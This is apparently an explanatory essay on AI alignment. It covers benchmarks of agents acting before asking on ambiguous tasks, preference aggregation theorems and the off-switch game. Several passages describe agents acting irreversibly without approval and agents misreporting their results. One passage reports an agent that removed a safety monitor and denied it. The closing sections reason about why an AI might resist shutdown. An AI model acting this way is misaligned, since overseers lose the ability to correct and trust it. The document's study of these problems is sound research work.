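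An AI can't ask about an ambiguity it hasn't noticed. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The request was ambiguous in 45 of the 201 tasks. For example, one user asked for Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when the thread contained two messages from Alice with that subject. Every model had instructions to ask instead of guessing. In 38.8% of runs on these ambiguous tasks, the model sent or changed something before asking. The rate ranged from 20.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62.2% for DeepSeek V3.2.

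Models acted too soon in 10.6% of ambiguous runs when the target stood alone, but in 76.1% when it belonged to something like an email thread or a series of meetings. The benchmark counts a lucky guess as a violation, so these figures overstate how often users got the wrong result. They still show that explicitly telling models to ask isn't enough to make them do so reliably.

Vague wording can be harder for an AI agent to notice than a missing detail. Pu and colleagues removed information from tasks in different ways and found that phrases like "the file" often led agents to make confident but incorrect assumptions. When the detail was deleted entirely, agents sometimes noticed more easily that something was missing.

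Constraints are the hardest thing for an AI to ask about. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, one complete and six with an ambiguous or missing goal, context or constraint. They ran five models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, in four kinds of agent software, for 20,160 runs in all. A run succeeded if the agent finished the task and broke none of the original constraints.

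| Version of the task | Finished the task | Succeeded | Estimated success if the agents' questions had led to full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | Not applicable |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents often got stuck and asked when the goal was missing, but they seldom had a reason to stop when a constraint was missing, because they could finish the job without it. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the last column by replacing the runs in which an agent asked with results from the complete version.

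The 0% shows that asking can't replace telling an AI its limits in advance. It doesn't show that the agents were careless, since a human contractor might also open a private folder if nobody had said it was private and nothing about it suggested so. Großmann, who doubts that alignment is solvable in general, accepts that developers can specify some narrow targets explicitly, such as a list of approved actions. An AI with such a list doesn't have to guess that a restriction exists.

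A newer model can ask for clarification less often than an older one. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), a helper told an AI where to place pieces. GPT-5 asked for clarification in 23.8% of turns when it received the pieces as text, while the later GPT-5.5 asked in 8.8%. The drop could be an improvement if GPT-5.5 understood more of the instructions, but it asked too rarely to show whether it was asking at the right times.

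Training can improve an AI's decisions about when to ask. In *CLEAT* (2026), an agent trained for this purpose asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across all instructions, clear and vague, it correctly judged whether a question was necessary about 84% of the time. That is far from certainty, but nothing in the Markov chain suggests that accuracy can't improve further.

### Acting before asking

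*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents become more cautious when a mistake would do more damage. The test used 69 routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting an old branch of a software project, with 32 versions of the instructions for each. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread irreversibly through a shared system. The agents could act without human approval.

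The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would spread, so the larger danger barely made them hesitate, contrary to what the example of the two files recommends. They asked more often when the target was unclear. Ji and colleagues suggest that this is because an unclear target gives an agent a specific question to ask, such as which branch the user means, while danger alone doesn't point to a missing fact.

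When agents acted on an unclear target, they usually got it wrong. Among the runs in which they acted, they did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of those with the most precise description of the target, but in only 8.6% of those with the vaguest. The tests included small models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger models may do better. How often a model asked also depended on the software around it. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's Codex program and in 10.5% inside another program, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues think this may be because Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking.

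If principals want to approve irreversible actions before the AI takes them, developers can have the surrounding software enforce this instead of relying on the AI's judgment. Approval works only if people read what they are approving. Ji and colleagues cite a report that users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of its permission requests. Many of those requests are presumably harmless, but a user who approves almost all of them may miss a harmful one.

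Irreversible actions seem to be rare so far, so it might be practical for an AI to ask for approval before each one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed how customers used the company's models and classified 0.8% of agents' actions as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

### Whether the questions help

Agents often do much better when they ask a question and someone answers it. Pu and colleagues began with tasks that models could usually complete, removed one or two important details, and gave the agents a way to question a simulated user who knew those details. The table shows results for 100 tasks that required various software tools. A task counts as a success if the agent completed it in at least one of three attempts.

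| Model | Runs in which it asked | Success with full instructions | Success with details missing | Success when it could ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 100% | 47% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 42% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 100% | 46% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 87% | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 93% | 44% | 65% |

Every model recovered more than two fifths of what it had lost, but none recovered everything. Asking more questions didn't reliably produce better results, since GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and succeeded slightly less. Agents also asked less when interrupting the user seemed more disruptive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions in 300 runs when the instructions described the user as a busy executive, compared with 266 when they described a supervisor who was waiting to answer, and it completed less of the work for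 the executive.

A clarifying question helps only if it addresses the ambiguity. In an example from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), a user asks for a figure from a table without saying which of its two years they mean. One model asks for "more context", the user repeats the request, and the model gives a wrong total of 131,028. A model trained to ask useful questions asks which period the user means and gives the correct figure, 73,260.

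Simply telling a model to ask more questions can make it ask many poor ones. Dutta and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 ambiguous factual questions and a simulated user who could clarify them. By default, the model made 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation. Instructing it to ask about any ambiguity cut wrong assumptions to 0.28, but the number of repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83, and the average conversation grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2. A more careful prompt, written after reviewing earlier mistakes, cut wrong assumptions only to 0.68, but 39% of conversations had no wrong assumptions or needless questions, the largest share.

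*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 website tasks. Simulated users, such as retired people and busy managers, put each task in their own words. On average, the models met 68.9% of the requirements when given the original instructions, but 44.1% when given the users' versions. Only 24% of the models' 609 questions were about something the user had left out. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting didn't improve its score, which went from 43.4% to 42.1%.

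In 59.9% of the cases where the score fell, the agent had acted on what the user said and still got a requirement wrong. Requirements the user never mentioned were the main cause in only 17.1%. If real users resemble the simulated ones, these models have less trouble with ambiguity than with carrying a request through many steps, a problem that asking more questions won't fix.

Evidence from real use is more encouraging but less precise. Anthropic looked at 500,000 Claude Code sessions and found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, Claude also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

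### Misreading an intention and disregarding it

An AI that deletes the wrong file may have misunderstood its principal, or it may have understood and deleted the file anyway, perhaps because this was the quickest way to finish a task. The impossibility claims about language apply only to the misunderstanding, which a clearer instruction or a better question could have prevented. Neither would help with an AI that knows what its principal wants and does something else.

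The agents in the Hugging Face incident recognized the attack as unintended and continued, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Acting against a known intention is a serious problem for the critics, but it would remain even if English had no ambiguity.

The two failures can be hard to tell apart from a model's behavior. When models in *Task Success Is Not Enough* forwarded an email without asking, they may have missed the second message, or they may have seen it and ignored the instruction to ask. Pointing out the second message and repeating the test could show which happened. A model that then asked had probably missed the ambiguity, while one that still guessed needs different training or stricter limits.

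An AI that disregards intentions could also use ambiguity to hide that. Howe and Yampolskiy warn that an advanced AI could use a tool for detecting ambiguity to produce it instead, writing contracts or software requirements with convenient double meanings. It could also ask ambiguous questions. Suppose it asks, "Shall I clear out the old records?" and its principal, thinking of duplicates, says yes. The AI could then delete the whole archive and claim it had permission. Asking therefore guards against honest mistakes, and only to the extent that the AI is willing to ask openly and report truthfully.

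Current agents don't always report accurately, whether or not they mean to mislead. Li and colleagues found that in 45% of the cases where an agent lost points on an information task, its final message was inconsistent with what had happened. On tasks that required an action, such as making a booking, simulated users initially believed that 56% of the failed attempts were complete. Not all of these users were misled, because some had asked the agent to stop early. The figure fell to 27% once the users saw what had changed on the website. Principals who check the result themselves would therefore catch many errors that they would miss if they relied on the AI's report.

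## What the aggregation theorems imply for one principal, ranked principals and equal principals

An AI that understood every instruction perfectly would still have to decide what to do when two of its principals wanted different things. How far Arrow's theorem limits such an AI depends on how many principals it has and whether they have equal standing. Condorcet's paradox can serve as a test case. In it, person 1 ranks three plans ABC, person 2 ranks them BCA and person 3 ranks them CAB, so majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

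### One principal

If the AI serves only person 1, it can copy that person's ranking, ABC. Copying works whatever person 1 prefers. It ranks x above y whenever everyone does, because person 1 is the only person whose preferences count, and its ranking of x and y doesn't depend on any third plan. Copying violates only one of Arrow's conditions, non-dictatorship. That condition protects other people whose preferences count, and here there are none, which is why the theorem is about groups of at least two.

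Some writers have argued that the same problem can arise within one person. Someone choosing between three jobs may care about how interesting the work is, how well it pays and where it is. If interest ranks the jobs ABC, pay ranks them BCA and location ranks them CAB, a person who goes by the majority of these criteria will end up in the same circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May reported an experiment in which 62 students compared three imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, and 17 of them gave circular answers. In 1991 the philosopher Gregory Kavka argued that a person with conflicting desires can face much the same difficulties as a group. Conitzer and colleagues suggest a version for AI, in which the "voters" are ethical principles that rank a model's possible answers.

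A person weighing several criteria differs from a group in two ways, though. First, people can often say how much one criterion matters compared with another, for instance that a shorter commute is worth $5,000 a year to them. Arrow's framework leaves out this kind of information. Second, a parent who always puts a child's safety above cost makes safety a dictator in Arrow's sense, but this isn't unfair, because criteria have no right to an equal say.

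Some choices are still hard. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a person's values can be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them all, so there may be no complete ranking for an AI to copy. This is a stronger objection to an AI that tries to maximize its principal's utility function than to one that follows instructions, as is Vinding's point about coarse preferences.

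An AI can still do harm if it handles such a choice badly. Suppose its undecided principal prefers job A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the AI asks them to compare two jobs and then compare the winner with the third, starting with A and B leads to C, starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with C and A leads to B. The AI could therefore get any of the three results by choosing the order of its questions. It would be better to show the person all three jobs, point out that their preferences form a circle, and let them decide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant should help with a hard choice without claiming to know which option is best.

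OpenAI takes a similar position in the October 2026 version of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can mention that the user might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

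People also change their minds. Suppose someone asks an AI on Monday to block gambling websites and on Friday to unblock them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if we treat the person on Monday and the person on Friday as two principals and merge their preferences, it is unclear how much weight each should get, and we ignore the practical unity of a person's life. An AI that always follows the latest instruction in effect makes Friday's self the dictator. That is usually what people want, but when it isn't, the AI can ask on Monday what to do if the person changes their mind.

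### Ranked principals

An AI with several principals can avoid the voting paradox by ranking them. Suppose person 1's wishes come first, person 2's count only where person 1 is indifferent, and person 3's count only where persons 1 and 2 are both indifferent. With the preferences above, the AI adopts ABC, even though persons 2 and 3 both prefer C to A.

This rule always produces a ranking, just as sorting a list by surname and then by first name always produces an order. It satisfies unanimity, because any unanimous group includes person 1. It also satisfies independence, because the order of A and C depends only on how the three people order A and C. But whenever person 1 strictly prefers one plan to another, the rule ranks that plan higher, so person 1 is a dictator in Arrow's sense. A strict principal hierarchy therefore stays consistent because it does not give its principals equal standing.

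How much the others lose depends on how many of the choices person 1 cares about. If person 1 objects to C but doesn't care about the choice between A and B, person 2 gets to make that choice. An Arrow dictator who cares about very little leaves nearly everything to the people ranked below. Developers of commercial AI seem to want a similar arrangement, in which the company sets a few firm limits and leaves customers a lot of freedom.

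Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes three layers, in which OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Mowshowitz compared the new text with the previous one and found this chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) already required models to obey developers and users unless an instruction fell into certain categories.

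OpenAI assigns a level of authority to each rule and instruction, so a user's instruction can outrank some of the company's own rules. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a request for help making a bomb is overruled by a hard safety rule that no developer or user can override. If a user asks the model to roast them, however, the request generally prevails over a weaker policy against abuse. According to Mowshowitz, a user must explicitly override some of the defaults, but the context of a conversation can be enough to override the weakest ones.

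Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models names three principals: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. The chapter *Understanding Principals* gives Anthropic the highest authority, though users keep some protections that operators can't remove. Anthropic wants Claude to put Anthropic's specific guidelines ahead of general helpfulness. But it says the deeper intention behind those guidelines is for Claude to behave safely and ethically, and that the guidelines should never conflict with the constitution as a whole.

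Both companies rank the model's developer first, but their rules handle conflicts differently. OpenAI's model is supposed to look up which instruction has more authority, while Claude has heuristics for weighing helpfulness against other values, which leaves more to its judgment. Looking up a rank is closer to the strict hierarchy above and easier to check afterwards. Weighing can avoid bad results when a trivial wish of a high-ranking principal conflicts with something very important to a low-ranking one, but the AI then has to compare how much is at stake for each. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models also need judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

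Both hierarchies also have a group at the top. Anthropic's authority belongs to its official decision-making processes, so the company has to settle disagreements among its own people before it can instruct Claude. Arrow's theorem applies to that stage. Companies settle such disagreements through boards, votes and managers with the final say, each of which gives up at least one of Arrow's conditions.

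A consistent set of rules doesn't guarantee that a model will follow them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, the company had said one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing it. No aggregation theorem explains that failure, because the agent could have left the monitor alone without combining anyone's preferences.

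### Protected choices and Sen's paradox

If low-ranking users keep some choices that nobody else can make for them, authority is divided. The economist Amartya Sen proved that dividing authority this way can conflict with unanimity. His example has two people, the Prude and the Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
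| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each person has the right to decide whether he reads the book. The Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so "nobody" must rank above "Prude". The Lewd would rather read it himself than have nobody read it, so "Lewd" must rank above "nobody". But both would rather the Prude read it than the Lewd, so unanimity requires "Prude" to rank above "Lewd". These three rankings form a cycle. Sen's theorem is that no rule can handle every combination of preferences, respect unanimity and give at least two people a protected choice of this kind. The theorem doesn't assume Arrow's independence condition.

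An AI that served both could let each decide what to read. The Lewd would then read the book, which both would consider worse than the Prude reading it. The loss comes entirely from their interest in each other's reading. An AI that ignored such interests would violate unanimity, but most people would probably accept this in order to have a private life. The two could also agree that the Prude will read the book and the Lewd won't, provided the AI lets people waive their protections.

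Sen's paradox therefore applies to a hierarchy with protected users only if the AI also has to do whatever all its principals prefer. OpenAI's models already don't have to do everything that developers and users agree on. Under OpenAI's hard rules, they must refuse to help with a bomb even if the developer and user both want it. Developers who want to protect users from each other can accept an occasional result that everyone dislikes, without needing a complete theory of human values.

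### Equal principals and training on human feedback

When persons 1, 2 and 3 have equal standing, the paradox returns. Each plan is one person's first choice, another's second and another's third, so a rule that treats the people alike and the plans alike can only produce a tie. Something else has to break the tie, such as a coin toss or the developer's own opinion.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies the theorems of Arrow and Sen to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns from their judgments to score answers, and training pushes the first model toward high-scoring answers. Mishra asks whether a representative group of raters could train a model democratically. In one of the paper's examples, the same rankings produce different winners under different voting rules, as with the 23 voters described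 earlier.

Developers can therefore end up with different models even if their raters have the same opinions. Mishra recommends that they publish their voting rule along with the model. Many developers don't think they have one, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that standard training on many people's comparisons is equivalent to the Borda count.

Under the Borda count, adding a near-copy of a losing answer can make that answer win. This matters for chatbots, which often produce several nearly identical answers. Suppose 52 raters prefer answer X to answer Y and 48 prefer Y, so X wins. Then someone adds Y2, a slightly clumsier version of Y that every rater ranks just below it. With two points for first place, one for second and none for third, X gets 104 points and Y gets 148. Y now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. For this reason, Conitzer and colleagues recommend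 "independence of clones" as a condition, and ranked pairs is one of the methods that meet it.

Mishra goes further and concludes that any AI trained in this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect. The theorems don't prove this. By Arrow's theorem, some combination of preferences will cause trouble for each rule, but a particular group of raters may not have that combination. If three people each chose a strict ranking of three options at random, majority voting would produce a circle in only 12 of the 216 possible combinations (about 5.6%) and a clear ranking in the rest. Real disagreements aren't random, and circles can be more common with larger groups and more options, but Arrow's theorem doesn't show how often trouble occurs.

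Mishra illustrates the argument from Sen's theorem with two raters and three statements about whether a political party is fascist. But with the rankings in the paper, one order of the statements satisfies both people's rights and everything they agree on, so there is no conflict. The theorem is still correct, as the example of the novel shows, but it is about a single outcome that everyone shares, and a chatbot can give different answers to different people. It can avoid racist language with a student who doesn't want to encounter it, without changing anyone else's conversation. The conflict returns for whatever all users share, such as the model's default behavior or its hard limits.

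### When it pays to mislead the AI

Equal principals also have a reason to misrepresent what they want. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three people rate an answer from 0 to 10, and the AI takes the average. One thinks the answer deserves a 3, and the other two each give it a 6. If the first person answers honestly, the average is 5. If that person says 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 they wanted.

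*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies the same problem for a robot that learns by watching several people work and then tries to maximize the sum of their payoffs. With only one person, the robot's goal is the same as that person's, so the person has every reason to teach it well. With several, each person wants to pull the robot toward their own goals. Fickinger and colleagues found that if the robot uses a common learning method that matches the average of everyone's behavior, a person does best by acting as if their ideal were *N* times their real ideal, minus the sum of what the others do, where *N* is the number of people. In the rating example this is 3 × 3 − 12 = −3, and the closest the scale allows is 0. Even in more complicated cases, a computer can find the best misleading behavior quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't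 prevent people from misleading the robot.

A better learning method can't remove the problem completely. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that if every participant in a procedure has a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do, then the procedure allows only two outcomes, lets one person choose from a fixed menu whatever the others say, or is a lottery between procedures of these two kinds. Neither kind is acceptable for a group of equals with many options. A strict hierarchy, by contrast, gives nobody a reason to lie, because the top principal gets what they ask for and the others can influence only the choices that the people above have left open.

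Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a real case of such manipulation. Microsoft released it on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations, and in less than 24 hours a group of pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues attribute this partly to the pranksters' extreme messages, which moved Tay much further than ordinary ones would have.

Gibbard's result has exceptions when people's preferences have a special form. If each rater wants the final score to be as close as possible to the one they prefer, the AI can use the median, the middle rating. The median of 3, 6 and 6 is 6, and it stays at 6 if the first person reports 0 instead of 3. Auctions use another exception, in which people pay for the effect they have on others, but Fickinger and colleagues don't assume that users pay the AI.

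Fickinger and colleagues' solution is to learn from what people do for their own benefit. Suppose a robot watches three gardeners each plant a private plot, then plants a plot they share. A gardener could pretend to care only about roses to influence the shared plot, but would then have to live with a private plot full of roses. Let β be how much people care about the direct results of their own work compared with what the robot does. If all payoffs are whole numbers no larger than *M*, nobody gains by pretending once β is greater than *M*. Smaller values of β also help. In a vote with three people and three options, the share of possible preferences that allow manipulation falls from a third when β is 0 to a ninth when β is 1.

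This protection works best when an AI contributes little. The more of the work an AI does, the less people's own efforts matter to them, and the less they lose by acting for show. The protection would be weakest with a very capable AI that ran most of a shared project.

### Comparing how much people care

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, thinks Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, since they, unlike Arrow's rules, might be able to compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's. The usual argument for doing so relies on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present it, the theorem makes three assumptions:

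1. Each person's preferences, including preferences about risky prospects, are consistent enough for a utility function to represent them, and so are the AI's.
2. Everyone has the same beliefs about how likely different outcomes are.
3. If everyone prefers one prospect to another, so does the AI.

Then the AI's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individual ones, U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ, where each *w* is a fixed weight. The sum gives each plan a single number, so the resulting ranking can't be circular. The table gives invented utilities for the three voters, with the same rankings as before.

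| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Person 3 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum with equal weights | 15 | 16 | 19 |
| Sum if person 1 counts double | 25 | 22 | 19 |

C wins with equal weights, and A wins if person 1 counts double. Harsanyi defended equal weights by arguing that a fair judge would imagine having an equal chance of being any of the people. But equal weights are meaningful only if the utilities are in the same units. Doubling all of person 1's numbers gives a utility function that represents the same preferences, so person 1's choices can't show which version is right. If the AI gives everyone a scale from 0 to 10, as in the table, it treats a mild preference about paint colors as equal to a preference about surviving an operation.

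It is sometimes easy to compare how much something matters to different people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of one person who finds a mask inconvenient and another who would become seriously ill if the first person didn't wear it. They conclude that such comparisons are possible but need a moral justification that utility theory can't supply. Developers who rely on these comparisons therefore avoid Arrow's theorem by making some value judgments of their own. They also give people a stronger reason to exaggerate, since a person who claims to care more gets more.

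What people tell an AI may also be the wrong thing to add up. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as evidence about the users' enjoyment, but not about whether the model should write the stories, and suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. They also suggest that when raters judge whether something is harmful, the people it could harm should get more weight. Both proposals abandon equal weights for good reasons, but they require someone to decide which people have a special claim.

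### Weaker conditions, agreed norms and separate systems

A group that doesn't want to compare strengths of preference can keep to rankings and weaken one of Arrow's conditions. Conitzer and colleagues propose doing this openly during training. A small jury would rank the same answers, and the developer would combine the rankings using a voting rule it had chosen and published before the model learned from them. They add that an AI doesn't always have to pick one winner. It could list three typical answers to a controversial question, or give each of them some of the time. Choosing among A, B and C by lottery treats the three voters equally, which is fine for an essay question but not for deciding where to build a hospital.

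Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people negotiate norms for each kind of AI system instead of trying to merge their preferences. Drivers agree on traffic rules even though they disagree about the purpose of life, and a self-driving car needs only the rules. A norm specifies which actions are acceptable without ranking all the outcomes, so it requires less than Arrow's framework does. Negotiators can also come up with new options. Every plan in the table above gives someone nothing. The three people might adopt a norm against that and look for a fourth plan worth 7 to each of them, which would have a higher total than A, B or C.

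Choosing norms is still a collective decision, and three people's collective preferences could form a cycle over norms as easily as over plans. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that agreeing on principles is likely to be far easier than agreeing on one scale for all consequences. If people can't agree, an AI could follow the norms they would have agreed to. This greatly reduces the effort of negotiating, but the AI then has to predict the result of a bargain that never took place, which requires knowing a good deal about what the parties value.

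Mishra advises building separate AI systems, each aligned with a particular group of users, instead of one for everybody. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group of friends who split up because they can't agree on a restaurant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think separate systems are no great loss when each has little effect on outsiders. Disagreement becomes dangerous when one group's AI can harm another group, as in a race between rival principals. Some decisions also can't be split. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of the US federal government, which may want a single system for everyone in the country.

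Dividing people into narrower groups tends to reduce disagreement and seems good enough for most consumer products. But each group still has to choose its own rules, and dividing people by opinion doesn't make their interests compatible. Critics and defenders of the impossibility claims each have a fair point here: developers have several workable ways to serve equal principals, but each requires a choice that the principals' preferences don't determine, and whoever makes that choice has some power over the rest.

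### Rankings of whole populations

The theorems of population ethics show that several moral principles conflict with each other. One person may believe all of them, so an AI with a single principal can face this problem even without any disagreement between people.

Eckersley describes a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius that involves four principles. In the illustrative numbers below, 100 stands for an excellent life and anything just above zero for a life barely worth living.

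| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| P | 100 people at 100 |
| Q | 100 people at 101, and 9,900 people at 1 |
| R | 10,000 people at 3 |
| S | 10,000 people at 4 |

Many people would accept each of the following judgments:

1. Q is no worse than P. The original people are better off, and the lives of the extra people are worth living.
2. R is at least as good as Q. It is perfectly equal, and its total welfare is 30,000 instead of 20,000.
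3. S is better than R, because everyone is better off.
4. P is at least as good as S. No number of lives barely worth living is better than a population with excellent lives.

In a complete ranking, the first three judgments make S better than P, which contradicts the fourth. Knowing how strongly people feel gets around Arrow's theorem but doesn't remove this contradiction, because the example already uses exact welfare levels. Eckersley argues that learning values from people doesn't help either. Any complete ranking of outcomes that the AI learns must violate at least one of the principles.

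Eckersley's solution is to leave some comparisons open, so that an AI could treat two populations as incomparable instead of calling one better or both equally good. He proves that leaving a single comparison open is never enough in a circle like this one. If the AI is undecided only between P and S but accepts the first three judgments, those judgments commit it to S. It has to leave at least two open, for example P with S and P with Q.

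He proves a similar result for an AI that thinks there is a correct ranking but isn't sure what it is. Any complete ranking breaks at least one of the four judgments, so the probabilities of breaking each one must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. In a circle with *n* steps, at least one must be 1/*n* or more. The AI therefore can't consistently be 90% sure of each of the four judgments.

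An AI that leaves some comparisons undecided still has to choose what to do. Eckersley lists several possibilities, including doing nothing, choosing at random, looking for a clearly better option, and asking for human supervision. One rule he considers is to take the action most likely to be best if it beats the next one by a set margin, and otherwise ask. This rule suits an instruction-following AI well, since a principal can settle a particular case without a complete theory of population ethics.

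But Eckersley warns that asking people helps only so much, because their own judgments contain the same conflict. Suppose an AI asks a planner to approve three changes in turn, from P to Q, from Q to R and from R to S. The planner may accept each one for the reasons above and end up with a result they would have refused if the AI had proposed it at the start. He adds that people often miss important ethical principles, and that a chain of their decisions can do more harm the more power they have. An AI could reduce this danger by showing the planner where the steps lead, but the planner would still have to give up one of the four judgments or leave the matter undecided.

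Few requests raise such questions directly, but Eckersley argues that they already arise on a smaller scale when hospital software allocates doctors' time or laboratory tests, because it trades off the length and quality of different people's lives. Health services make these decisions with formulas, such as the British measure of quality-adjusted years of life, and the theorems apply to those formulas too. Officials cope by making exceptions when a formula gives an unacceptable answer. An AI that acted on a complete ranking without waiting for a decision would make no exceptions. This is an objection to ambitious value alignment, but not to an AI that waits.

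Eckersley also suspects that uncertainty would make a powerful AI less dangerous. An agent that is certain of an open-ended goal has a reason to disempower anyone who might interfere with it. He conjectures that an agent with uncertain objectives would disempower only those who probably threatened many different goals. He offers no proof, and an AI could be unsure about population ethics but still quite sure that it didn't want anyone to switch it off.

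## Whether accepting correction removes the need to specify values

If people can always stop an AI and change its goal, they don't have to get the goal right before they turn it on. They can start with a rough goal and fix it when something goes wrong. But Soares and colleagues pointed out that the AI usually has a reason to prevent the fix, because it will do worse by its current goal afterwards. Some researchers have tried to remove this reason by making the AI unsure what people want. Others make accepting correction part of the goal.

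### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is considering an action. The robot can act at once, bypassing its human overseer, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the overseer to approve it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to get the best result for the overseer, but it doesn't know how much the overseer would value the action.

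Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. An accurate overseer would approve the action in the good case and stop it in the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, and the robot should wait.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for an accurate overseer's decision is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would turn out good or bad, because it learns which from the overseer's decision. If the overseer pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing and have no reason to wait.

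Now suppose the overseer gives the wrong answer 20% of the time.

| Chance that the action is good | Overseer's error rate | Act at once | Switch off | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% | 20% | −2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 0% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 95% | 20% | 8.5 | 0 | 7.4 |

In the last row, the robot does better by ignoring the overseer, who would block a good action 19% of the time and stop a bad one only 4% of the time. With this overseer, the robot has no reason to wait once it is more than about 89% confident. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) makes the same point about a robot that is too certain of what an irrational human wants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

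An AI is sometimes right to ignore its overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. But a robot that is 95% confident will make the same calculation whether or not its confidence is justified, and people need the off switch most when the robot is wrong.

An accurate overseer may not be enough either. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that a robot might mishear a "yes" as a "no", which has the same effect as an overseer's error. A robot designed to give extra weight to the worst case might also avoid asking, because the answer could be misleading. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot can have a reason to disable its off switch even when the overseer is perfectly rational, if the two have different information. For example, the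 robot may have checked an action and found that it is worth +10, while the overseer knows only the original odds. The overseer calculates an average of −2 from those odds and says no. The robot therefore gets 0 if it waits and 10 if it goes ahead. Explaining this to the overseer would help only if the overseer could tell that the robot was right.

### Fully updated deference

The AI in this game has a reason to wait because it is uncertain about its goal, and a capable AI will reduce that uncertainty by learning. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an AI that has learned all it can about its goal will have no further reason to defer to anyone.

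In Arbital's example, an AI thinks that one of three goals is correct and that people know which. It starts to pursue one of them, sees its programmers walking toward the off switch, and concludes that this goal must be wrong. Shutting down then looks attractive, because people will pursue the correct goal, whereas the AI would have to compromise between the two that remain. Suppose the AI values the compromise at 5 and shutting down at 6. But it could also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is correct, and then pursue that goal more effectively than people can. If it values this option at 9, it has a reason to resist shutdown now, long before it has finished learning.

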